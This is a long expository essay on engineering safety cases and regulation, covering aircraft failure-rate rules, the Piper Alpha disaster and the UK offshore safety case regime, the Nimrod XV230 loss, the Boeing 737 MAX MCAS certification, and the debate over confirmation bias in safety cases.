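The first limit also helps to set the maintenance schedule. If a backup fails unnoticed once in a million hours, mechanics have to check it at least every 1,000 hours to keep the chance that it is broken below 1 in 1,000. Checks that the safety assessment depends on must now be listed in the aircraft's official airworthiness limitations. The FAA illustrates their importance with Alaska Airlines Flight 261. A badly lubricated part of the plane's tail controls wore out, and it crashed in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The FAA's example of a hidden failure is Lauda Air Flight 004, which crashed after two failures in a thrust reverser, one of them hidden. The FAA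 later required a third lock, so that three failures would be needed to cause the same accident.

The 2024 rule also restored an explicit ban on designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. The FAA had accidentally dropped the ban from the general rule in 1970, but manufacturers kept following it. Much of the rest of the 2024 rule was also established practice. An industry advisory group had recommended consistent rules on hidden failures in 2010, and EASA adopted them in 2020. American manufacturers already had to meet the European rules to sell aircraft in Europe, so the FAA estimated that its rule would cost them little or nothing. The FAA had proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to all serious hidden failures, but moved that provision to guidance after companies and foreign regulators objected.

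### Whether the calculations made flying safer

The National Academies' *Recommended Safety Management Process*, a report from the late 1990s, judged the existing process "highly effective" because malfunctioning systems caused few accidents. This is some evidence that the limit worked, but British regulators had put such malfunctions at only a tenth of accidents even before they introduced it. Stronger evidence is that aircraft came to depend on far more complex systems over the following decades without those systems becoming a leading cause of accidents. The calculations may well have helped, but so may more reliable electronics and the lessons of earlier crashes.

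The National Academies worried more about what happened after certification. In 1997 the FAA's certification service spent 53% of its budget on certifying products and 35% on keeping aircraft already in service safe, although it ranked the second as more important. A few years of flying may show that an assessment assumed the wrong failure rate or pilot response. Vincent wrote in 2021 that the industry still had no systematic process for checking such assumptions over an aircraft's whole life, and that engineers might go back to the original assessment only after an accident or a near miss.

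## Offshore oil after Piper Alpha: the operator must make the case

By the 1980s, an aircraft maker had to convince a regulator that an aircraft's systems were very unlikely to cause a fatal crash before an airline could carry passengers in it. The operator of a North Sea oil platform only had to follow detailed safety rules, and government inspectors came aboard from time to time to check that it did. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 men. Since the end of November 1995, it has been illegal to run an oil or gas installation in British waters unless the regulator has accepted a safety case for it.

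### Rules and inspections before 1988

*Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) traces the earlier rules to the inquiry into another disaster, the collapse of the drilling rig *Sea Gem*. A 1971 act gave each installation a manager with powers like those of a ship's captain, and ministers later added regulations on operations, emergency procedures and construction. The Department of Energy enforced most of these rules, and it was also responsible for promoting oil and gas production. *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* (1993), an article by a Glasgow professor in The Independent, describes an industry that the big oil companies had run "virtually on their own terms".

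In 1980 a committee under J. H. Burgoyne reviewed these arrangements. Parliament was still arguing about its report ten years later (Hansard, 1990). The opposition's Frank Dobson said the committee had recommended goal-setting rules and a single safety agency, and that the government had done virtually nothing about either by 1988. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, did not mention goal-setting rules in his reply, but said that most of the committee had wanted his department to keep responsibility for safety and that the government had followed this advice.

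Factories on land already had to do more. An explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough killed 28 workers in 1974, and a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin two years later. These and other accidents led to a European directive, which Britain put into effect in 1984, four years before Piper Alpha. Operators of the most dangerous onshore plants then had to send HSE, the workplace regulator, a report on their major hazards. These reports were a rough version of the safety case, but HSE did not formally accept or reject them, and the requirement did not apply to offshore oil platforms.

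### What failed on Piper Alpha

The American company Occidental ran the Piper Alpha platform, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. The platform was built to produce oil, and Occidental later added gas-treatment equipment. Macleod and Richardson (2018) point out in *Piper Alpha* that this equipment stood beside the control room and under the electrical supply, the radio room and the accommodation. The original safety design allowed for fires, but nobody had properly revised it to allow for an explosion.

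The first measure to fail was the *permit-to-work* system. A permit is a form that authorizes a maintenance job, and everyone else should be able to learn from it which equipment is out of use. On 6 July, one of two pumps that handled condensate, a liquid consisting mostly of propane, was out of use for maintenance. There was one permit for work on the pump and another for work on its pressure relief valve, on the floor above. Workers had removed the valve and covered the opening with a metal plate, which they did not test for leaks.

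At about 21:45 the other pump stopped, and the night shift could not restart it. They knew work on the first pump had not begun and apparently did not know its valve was missing, so they probably tried to bring it back into use. The suspended permits were in the safety office, where staff filed them by trade rather than location, and the day shift had not mentioned the valve. As little as 30 kilograms of condensate escaped through the loose plate and exploded at about 22:00. Most of the physical evidence sank, so this is only the most likely explanation.

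Occidental had an earlier warning in September 1987, when an accident that killed a worker on the platform exposed faults in the permit system and the handover between shifts. The company was prosecuted and fined, but the faults remained.

Piper Alpha also had pumps that could spray seawater on a fire. They were designed to start automatically, which could endanger a diver near the intake. Other platforms switched their pumps to manual only when divers were working close by, but Piper Alpha's crew did so whenever divers were in the sea, which was most of the time. Vielvoye (1990), reporting on the inquiry's findings in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, notes that this practice continued despite a recommendation to change it. On the night of the fire, the pumps were on manual, and smoke and flames made it impossible to reach them.

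The pumps might not have helped much anyway, because scale would have blocked many of the spray heads. This was an old problem, and Occidental had not finished replacing the pipes. Water could not have put out the fires, but it might have cooled a pipe carrying high-pressure gas from another platform, Tartan. At about 22:20 that pipe burst and began releasing about three tonnes of gas a second. Macleod and Richardson think the platform was doomed from then on.

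Tartan and a third platform, Claymore, kept sending oil into a pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha. A shutdown valve on Piper Alpha seems not to have closed tightly, so some of their oil flowed back and fed the fire beneath the gas pipes. Tartan began to shut down its oil production about 40 minutes after the first explosion, and Claymore did so after about an hour. A support ship with powerful water cannon was close by, but its crew opened so many at once that the pressure fell too low for the cannon to work.

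The evacuation plan relied on helicopters, but smoke covered the landing deck within about a minute. Nobody managed to launch a lifeboat. At least 81 men sheltered in the main accommodation block. Nobody made a systematic attempt to lead them out, and everyone who stayed died. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived, most of them by climbing down ropes or jumping into the sea. Two crew members of a rescue boat also died.

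The day before the disaster, Occidental could truthfully have told an inspector that Piper Alpha had a permit system, fire pumps, spray heads, lifeboats and an evacuation plan. The inspector could easily have found some of the faults by testing the spray heads or asking to see how staff filed the permits. The weakness in the evacuation plan was harder to find, because the plan would have worked in many emergencies. Somebody had to ask what would happen if the first explosion filled the landing deck with smoke.

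### Cullen's report

A week after the disaster, the government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. His report, published in November 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the government immediately accepted them all.

The Department of Energy inspected Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before the disaster. Cullen saw a striking difference between what the inspectors found and what witnesses told him about the platform. He judged the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". They had missed several clear faults that were easy to find.

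Part of the trouble was a shortage of inspectors. Dobson told Parliament that the department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Wakeham said the number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60, though he was speaking two years after the disaster and may have been counting more kinds of staff. Cullen agreed that there had been too few inspectors, with too little guidance, but he doubted that more of them would solve the problem. An inspector who visits once a year and looks at a sample of the equipment cannot find out how the company manages safety the rest of the year. Cullen also thought many of the rules were out of date. He warned that they discouraged better ideas and that companies could put compliance ahead of wider questions of safety.

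Cullen's main recommendation was that each operator should write a safety case for each installation and submit it to the regulator. The case should show that the operator had identified the major hazards and controlled them. It should also show that the people on board would have a temporary refuge from fire and smoke and a safe way to leave. The operator would have to describe its *safety management system*, meaning how it set safety standards, met them, and checked that it did. It would audit this system regularly, and the regulator would review some of the audits and carry out its own. New regulations should mostly set goals, though he wanted to keep detailed rules in some areas.

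Cullen also recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. The department also promoted production, but according to Wakeham, Cullen found no evidence that it had put production before safety, and did not base his recommendation on the question of independence. Wakeham had an obvious interest in stressing this, but his account fits Cullen's other criticisms, which concern how the inspectors worked.

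In 1989, before the new system was in place, ministers acted on the most obvious danger by requiring operators to fit emergency shutdown valves to pipelines. This was an old-fashioned prescriptive rule, and companies spent heavily on the valves in 1990, before any safety case was due. When engineers already know the problem and how to fix it, a rule can be much quicker than asking every operator to make a safety case.

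### What an operator had to demonstrate

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1992) came into force on 31 May 1993. Operators of fixed platforms and owners of mobile rigs had until 30 November that year to submit cases for their existing installations. From 30 November 1995, they could not legally run an installation without an accepted case. Each case had to demonstrate that:

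1. the company had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
2. it had evaluated the risks, and had reduced them, or would reduce them, until they were as low as reasonably practicable;
3. its safety management system was good enough to ensure that it complied with safety law;
4. it had adequate arrangements for auditing that system.

Barrell, who ran HSE's new offshore division, stressed that onshore reports only had to give certain information, while an offshore case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate. Some people HSE consulted objected to formal acceptance, which went further than the onshore rules. Barrell replied that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then not say whether it had succeeded. He also thought offshore workers deserved more assurance because they are isolated and fire can reach them very quickly.

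| | Offshore before Piper Alpha | Onshore plants from 1984 | Offshore under the 1992 regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the evidence | Mainly government inspectors | The operator | The operator or rig owner |
| What counted as evidence | Compliance with detailed rules | A report on the major hazards | A demonstration that risks were as low as reasonably practicable and management was adequate |
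| Who judged it | The Department of Energy | HSE, without formally accepting the report | HSE, which accepted or refused the case |
| What happened if it was missing | Work continued unless inspectors found a fault and acted | HSE could demand more information | The installation could not legally operate |

The regulations also required operators to follow their own safety cases, so each operator wrote some of the rules that legally bound it. If a company wrote in its case that its fire pumps would stay on automatic except when divers were near the intakes, it would break the law by leaving them on manual all week.

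### Quantitative risk assessment

Cases also had to include a *quantitative risk assessment*, which estimates how often each kind of accident would happen and how many people it would kill. The analyst starts with an event such as a gas leak and takes its frequency from past records. The analyst then works through what might follow, including whether the gas catches fire, whether the water spray works, and whether the refuge holds out until people can leave. Multiplying the leak's frequency by the probabilities along each path gives the frequency of each outcome.

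Suppose that a platform has a serious gas leak once in ten years, that one leak in 20 catches fire, that the water spray fails in one fire in ten, and that such a fire would then kill 40 people. The expected number of deaths from this path is

1/10 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 40 = 0.02 a year

The company would do the same for every other path and add up the results. It could then compare possible improvements. A second set of pumps that cut the spray's failure rate to one in a hundred would save 0.018 lives a year, and the company could weigh that against the pumps' cost, as ALARP requires.

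The answer is only as good as the assumptions. If the crew usually leaves the pumps on manual and nobody can reach them in a fire, the spray will fail almost every time, and the expected number of deaths is

1/10 × 1/20 × 1 × 40 = 0.2 a year

or ten times the first estimate. An analyst who took the pumps' reliability from a manufacturer's data would never notice. This is one reason Cullen wanted the case to cover management as well as equipment.

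Barrell described the method as an aid to engineering judgment and warned against using it mechanically. Many managers who had to use it had similar reservations. They found it helpful for ranking risks and planning maintenance, and it sometimes revealed dangers they had not known about. But some distrusted the totals of expected deaths, and others struggled to accept results that contradicted their own experience. Most companies had hired contractors to do the calculations, which made it harder for their own staff to understand or challenge the results.

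### How HSE judged the first cases

A regulator needs many more experts to judge arguments than to check equipment against rules. HSE's offshore division had about 100 staff when it took over regulating offshore safety in April 1991 and 226 a year later, and it was aiming for 400. The government planned to raise the division's annual budget from £13 million to £35 million.

*An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports that HSE received all 216 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline. By the end of March 1995, HSE had finished assessing 92 of them, against a plan of 118, and had accepted 89. It had eight months left to deal with more than 120 others.

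When HSE's assessors found a problem with a case, they usually discussed it with the company before sending a written objection. They had sent 13 objections of the most serious kind, which the company had to resolve before HSE would accept the case, and 575 of the next kind, which might prevent acceptance. Companies had resolved all but 43 of these. In a limited sample, about 45% of the objections concerned engineering, 40% the analysis of hazards and risks, and 15% management.

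Some of the objections led to changes. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform after HSE asked about a catastrophic failure of the moorings. Another agreed to add heat protection along the route from the refuge to the lifeboats. The owner of one drilling rig had to redo much of its risk assessment because HSE found fundamental flaws in it. Such changes cost between about £10,000 and about £8 million.

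The owner of another rig could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable and would not commit to improving the rig, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. The owner's failure to make its argument was enough to keep the rig from working there, whereas under the old system an inspector would have had to find a specific fault and act on it.

In the same limited sample, however, only about 10% of objections led to tangible safety improvements. Another 45% led the company to clarify its case, and 45% led it to supply more information. If the sample was typical, the 588 objections produced about 59 real changes, and the rest improved only the documents. HSE had not formally refused any case. This could mean either that companies fixed their problems in time, as the rig owner's withdrawal suggests, or that HSE was reluctant to shut down a producing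 platform.

HSE argued that the number of its objections was a poor measure of the system's effect, because a company that knows experts will examine its case has good reason to find and fix problems before submitting it. This is plausible, and the spending figures support it. Safety cases had cost the industry about £1.2–1.4 billion by the end of 1995, at the low end of HSE's forecast. The 19 companies that gave researchers detailed figures had spent or planned to spend £971 million between 1992 and 1995. About 14% of this was for preparing the cases and 80% was for work on the installations, including £202 million for temporary refuges and £121 million for moving or separating accommodation.

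### Whether it made platforms safer

The evaluation's most impressive figure comes from 13 installations whose safety cases estimated the risk before and after planned improvements. The expected number of deaths on all 13 together fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. The Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* later presented this estimate as if safety cases had already cut the average worker's risk by that much.

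HSE had been much more careful. The figures were forecasts by the operators and their contractors, not counts of deaths, and they included the effect of work that was still to be done. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall, and their owners were rebuilding them partly for commercial reasons. HSE chose the 13 cases because they contained enough numbers, and did not test whether they were typical. The highest individual risk in the group, at a small installation that usually had nobody on board, did not fall.

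The totals may also be twice as high as they should be. One of the old platforms had 155 people on board and an estimated risk of death of 0.0039 per person per year. HSE's total of 4 can be reproduced only by doubling the number on board to include the crew on leave:

0.0039 × 155 × 2 ≈ 1.2 deaths a year

But HSE defined the risk as that of a person on the platform all year. If the operators used the same definition, the two crews share that risk and the doubling is a mistake. The expected deaths on the 13 installations would then have fallen from about 2 a year to about 0.6, though the percentage would hardly change.

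A comparison with actual deaths gives another reason for caution. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce. If they were typical, 4 deaths a year on them would mean about 50 a year across the industry, or 25 without the doubling. Charles Woolfson, a researcher at the University of Glasgow and a critic of the industry, put the actual toll at 400 in 25 years, or 16 a year, including Piper Alpha. Either the sample was unusually dangerous or the operators overestimated how high the risk was before the work. If they overestimated it, the improvement was smaller than it looked.

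The long-term record is encouraging but hard to interpret. No accident on a British platform since 1988 has come close to Piper Alpha's death toll. Suppose, though, that nothing had changed and that such a disaster happened on average once every 20 years, which is roughly what the industry's history up to 1988 would suggest. The chance of seeing none in the next 38 years would be

e^(−38/20) ≈ 0.15

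so a long quiet period is fairly good evidence of lower risk, but luck could also explain it. The rate of once in 20 years is also very uncertain, because it comes from a single event.

Smaller accidents are common enough to track. Cullen recommended that the regulator keep a database of oil and gas leaks and look for trends, which makes sense because a major fire usually begins with a leak. But any such record depends on what companies report, and Woolfson claimed to have evidence that the industry was "massaging" its injury statistics to avoid attention from regulators.

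Writing shortly before the 1997 general election, Woolfson also said that the rate of deaths and serious injuries had not significantly improved since Piper Alpha and might be rising. Safety cases are about explosions and other major accidents, but HSE had predicted that better management would reduce everyday accidents such as falls too. It expected this reduction to be worth £1.5–3.5 billion by 2006, compared with £1.1 billion from preventing catastrophes. Woolfson's figures were therefore a fair test of HSE's forecast, even if most of the deaths and injuries came from everyday accidents. They came too early to prove the forecast wrong, though, because HSE had said that the benefits would be modest at first.

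Workers are another source of evidence, since they see whether people follow the procedures. Aberdeen University surveyed 1,102 of them for HSE in 1995, and 72% said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. This is better evidence of morale than of safety. Nearly a quarter of them thought that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, when in fact the operator writes it and HSE decides whether to accept it. Workers also had reason to keep quiet about problems. In Hansard (1991), MPs describe contract workers who feared that asking about safety would get them marked "not required back". The government said it had seen no evidence of this, but in 1992 Parliament made it illegal to dismiss safety representatives for doing their job.

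### Too much industry influence, or too many pages

Woolfson mainly objected that the industry had too much influence over its regulator. He and his colleagues had obtained confidential letters in which the oil companies' association and government officials worked together on a list of rules to remove. He thought companies praised goal-setting rules because these let them decide how much safety was enough, and dismissed any specific requirement as old-fashioned. His example was Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. Some of his sources said 11 important safety valves had failed to work properly when the platform shut down. The regulator listed failings, some nearly a year old, and asked for a written reply within 28 days.

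HSE's evaluation partly supports him. Managers overwhelmingly favored safety cases, and their most common fear was that detailed rules would return. They would probably hold these views if the new system worked well, but also if it suited them. But Burgoyne's committee had recommended goal-setting rules in 1980, and Cullen recommended them again after hearing in detail how badly one operator had behaved, so the industry did not invent them for its own convenience. The valves on Piper Bravo are a better argument against weak enforcement than against safety cases. The two are hard to separate, though, because a regulator's power to refuse a safety case is worth much less if it is unwilling to act when an operator falls short.

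Criticism later came from engineers who supported the system. In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), Thompson and Taylor, who work for a consultancy in Aberdeen, complain that cases have grown to between 800 and 1,000 pages and that most of the workforce never reads them. Each of the regulator's specialists wants enough detail to check their own subject, they write, and cases end up covering such things as windows and washbasins. The number of regulations grew from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015. Thompson and Taylor think many companies now write a case to satisfy the regulator's templates, whereas Cullen wanted them to question whether their own installations were safe. They call this practice "at best ill-advised and at worst dangerous".

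They would keep safety cases, and they accept the common view that writing one during design makes a major accident less likely. But they would build the document around the equipment that prevents major accidents. For each piece of equipment, the case would state what it must do, how the company chose that standard, and how anyone could check that the equipment still meets it. Everything else could go in linked documents. On Piper Alpha, such a case would have had to state how quickly the fire pumps must start, and a reader could have compared that requirement with the pumps' switch, which was set to manual.

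The European Union modelled its 2013 offshore safety law on the British system after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, though the United States did not adopt that system. Britain then had to revise its own regulations to match the EU law. HSE reviewed the revised regulations in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019). It consulted companies, safety representatives and its own inspectors, who knew the system well but were all part of it. Most thought that a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. Many saw only "minimal improvements" from the latest changes, and they generally felt that safety cases were still growing and becoming harder to use.

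## When the proof existed only on paper: Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator's power to reject a safety case protects people only if somebody finds the case's mistakes. Britain's Ministry of Defence had signed off a safety case for its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft by 2005, and the FAA accepted Boeing's assessments of the 737 MAX airliner in 2017. Both sets of documents were wrong about hazards that later destroyed aircraft and killed 360 people.

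### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in midair over southern Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They turned toward Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

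The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* two years later, in 2009. The Nimrod was a military version of the Comet airliner. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had ignited on a duct carrying very hot air, and that the fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve during refueling. If so, the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out, no part of the aircraft had broken. Engineers had created the danger in stages. They added the duct in about 1969, an air-conditioning pack supplied by the duct in about 1979, and permanent refueling equipment in about 1989.

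Safety cases exist to find dangers like this one, and regulations introduced in September 2002 required them for military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to figures from the review cited in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

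BAE left 40% of the hazards "open", with work still to do on them, and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct was in both groups. According to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE deliberately did not tell the project team or QinetiQ at meetings in 2004 how many hazards it had left open. The review also found that the project team did not read BAE's reports carefully and later rated the fire risk from the duct as "tolerable", and that QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

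An open hazard is not a mistake in itself, and an honest list of unfinished work would have been useful to the people who had to finish it. The factual errors are harder to excuse. The Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates British military flying, lists several:

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area around the duct | There was no such system in that area |
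| The duct was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft were having about one leak a fortnight |

Anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected most of these errors. But operators at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss, did not know that the safety case existed, and it was available in full only at one computer terminal in a BAE office.

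The estimate for leaks was wrong by an enormous margin. Suppose that the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year. At one leak per million hours, it would have had one leak a century, rather than 26 a year. The authors may have meant the rate to apply to each coupling separately, but then every aircraft would have needed about 2,600 couplings to leak so often:

26 leaks ÷ (10,000 hours ÷ 1,000,000 hours) = 2,600

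### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave explains that the work was so careless because everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. They thought they were writing down what they already knew.

Thirty years is weaker evidence than it sounds. At 10,000 hours a year, the fleet would have flown 300,000 hours. By the rule that applies to aircraft tests, 300,000 hours without a fire of this kind could rule out only a rate worse than about

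3 ÷ 300,000 = 1 in 100,000 hours

At that rate, the fleet would have one such fire every ten years. Part of the record also came from before the permanent refueling equipment was introduced in about 1989, and before the RAF began using its Nimrods much more heavily in the late 1990s. The fleet had also had a warning in November 2004, when another Nimrod's hot-air duct ruptured while the safety case was still being prepared.

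Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident. That is a strong claim about a hypothetical, but the evidence for it is good. Crews already knew that fuel could escape from the valve during refueling and re-enter the fuselage further aft. To identify the fire risk, a competent team would only have had to check what was hot in that part of the aircraft.

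He criticized ten individuals, including two former heads of the ministry's logistics organization, which had been ordered to cut its costs by 20% in five years. The ministry needed the aircraft to keep flying, and its own project team judged the safety case. Nobody outside the ministry had the power to ground the fleet over the 40% of hazards that were still open. HSE, by contrast, could refuse an oil company's safety case and ran no platforms itself.

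In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil industry in Aberdeen, Haddon-Cave (2013) recalled that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. The most important called for an independent regulator of military flying, which became the Military Aviation Authority. He also wanted safety cases to be short, readable and written by the organization itself rather than by consultants, with proper input from the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would start from what could go wrong.

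The new name did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority still calls them safety cases. The Authority admits in its manual that they are "all too often" a store of evidence with no argument connecting it to the conclusion. So an independent regulator and a well-known disaster have not been enough to end the problem.

### How Boeing assessed MCAS

The 737 MAX was the latest version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in certain maneuvers. Boeing countered this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

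On 29 October 2018, one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

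Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, examined Boeing's analysis. For normal flight, Boeing had graded this failure "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The FAA allows a major failure to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours and, unlike a catastrophic one, to result from a single fault. The grade therefore made it acceptable for MCAS to depend on one sensor.

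The grade made sense only if pilots almost always recovered. Suppose that MCAS activated wrongly as often as the limit allowed. To keep fatal crashes from this cause below one in a billion hours, pilots could fail to recover only once in 10,000 times:

1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 1 billion

The NTSB describes three flights on which a false reading set off MCAS, and two of them crashed. On the third, the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before its crash, the pilots cut off electrical power to the tail mechanism and landed safely. Three flights are a very small sample, but two crashes in three would be extremely unlikely if pilots failed only once in 10,000 times.

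Boeing assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would easily recognize the problem and act immediately, without needing exceptional skill or strength. It did not pick a success rate for pilots and try to justify it. Boeing tested the failure in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that would make MCAS do this. The crews on the real flights faced a harder emergency than the one Boeing tested, because the false reading also set off a *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly considered how all these warnings together would affect the pilots.

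FAA guidance assumed that a pilot would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds, but Boeing had evidence that it could take longer. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote in 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing was not required to tell the FAA about this test, and the committee found no evidence that it did.

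### A bigger system with the same grade

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds, so the aircraft would meet the FAA's stall requirements. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing did not reassess the system afterwards or analyze what would happen if one or more parts failed. The NTSB reports that Boeing had pilots try the new version in a simulator and decided to keep the same hazard grade. Both accounts may be right, because a simulator test can show how pilots react to a tail movement without anyone analyzing which faults could cause it.

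Michael Teal, the engineer who approved the change, later told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had not heard about the 10-second test either. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the added power until after the Lion Air crash.

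The FAA had also approved the MAX with an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed. A software mistake kept it from working on more than 80% of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 but put off the repair and kept delivering aircraft with the fault.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's staff replied that if so, the regulations were at fault. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the NTSB had reported the main facts about the sensor, the grade and the assumptions a year earlier, so those facts do not depend on the committee.

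### Checking by the company's own staff

The FAA does not have enough staff to check a whole airliner, so it delegates much of the work to *authorized representatives*, employees of the manufacturer who check designs on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft far better than an outsider could, but the company pays them and decides whether to promote them.

In 2015 one of these representatives asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In 2016 one raised concerns about false readings and about whether pilots could cope with repeated activations. Boeing colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. Four representatives knew about the 10-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

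At a meeting in 2013, a representative had agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". In other words, Boeing chose this description because it expected the FAA to examine a new function more closely.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a draft survey of FAA staff from 2020, 43% of those who replied thought the agency delegated too much. Representatives who stayed silent did not always break FAA rules. This is probably the more serious problem, because the FAA relied on them to observe on its behalf without clearly requiring them to report what they saw.

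### The warning in 2006

The NTSB was worried about pilots' mistakes long before MCAS existed. Its *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006) reviewed four crashes that had killed 715 people. The NTSB judged the certification process sound, but found that safety assessments did not have to consider failures in how people and aircraft systems interact. Manufacturers did study how pilots handled a new aircraft, but the most thorough tests used experienced test pilots and took place after most of the safety assessments were finished and the design was settled.

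The NTSB recommended that the FAA change its guidance to cover these failures. It pointed out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already used estimates of human error when it analyzed control rooms. Thirteen years later, when the NTSB examined the MAX, the guidance on system safety assessments still dated from 1988.

In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, and about how that system can fail. Before the FAA delegates checks on a critical design feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about human behavior. The FAA must also approve the individual employees who check on its behalf, and the act bars their supervisors from interfering with that work.

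Some of this has been slow to take effect or has been relaxed. In 2024 the FAA ordered large manufacturers to set up safety management systems, as the act required, but gave them three years to do it. The act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts, which the MAX lacks. When two further versions of the MAX were clearly going to miss that deadline, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safeguards. The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed the company's authority to do that work for three years. The FAA's 2024 guidance still allows the kind of assumption about pilots that proved wrong on the MAX.

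### Leveson, Wilkinson and the search for good news

The Nimrod disaster also became evidence in a wider argument about safety cases. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized them in a 2011 paper that attracted attention after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, when some Americans wanted their offshore industry to adopt safety cases. Her most important objection is that safety cases invite *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who have to show that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so, and they can usually find some.

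A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 90% of designs are safe, and that authors who look only for good news can write a convincing case for 95% of the safe designs and 80% of the dangerous ones. The chance that a design with a convincing case is safe is then

(0.90 × 0.95) ÷ (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) ≈ 0.91

which is hardly better than the 90% that anyone could have assumed without reading a page. Now suppose that a determined critic attacks each case, and that 90% of the cases for safe designs survive, but only 20% of those for dangerous ones. The chance becomes

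(0.90 × 0.90) ÷ (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20) ≈ 0.98

and the share of accepted designs that are dangerous falls from about 9% to about 2%. The figures are invented, but they show that a safety case is worth little unless a dangerous system would probably fail to get one.

In his reply to Leveson's paper, also titled *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Wilkinson accepts the point about confirmation bias. He says this is why regulators in Britain and Australia challenge safety cases so rigorously, and complains that Leveson pays too little attention to the regulator's role. He also thinks she relies too much on the Nimrod, which he regards as a badly flawed version of the safety case system. Wilkinson spent ten years in HSE's offshore division and helped design Australia's offshore regulator, so he knows the system well and has reason to defend it.

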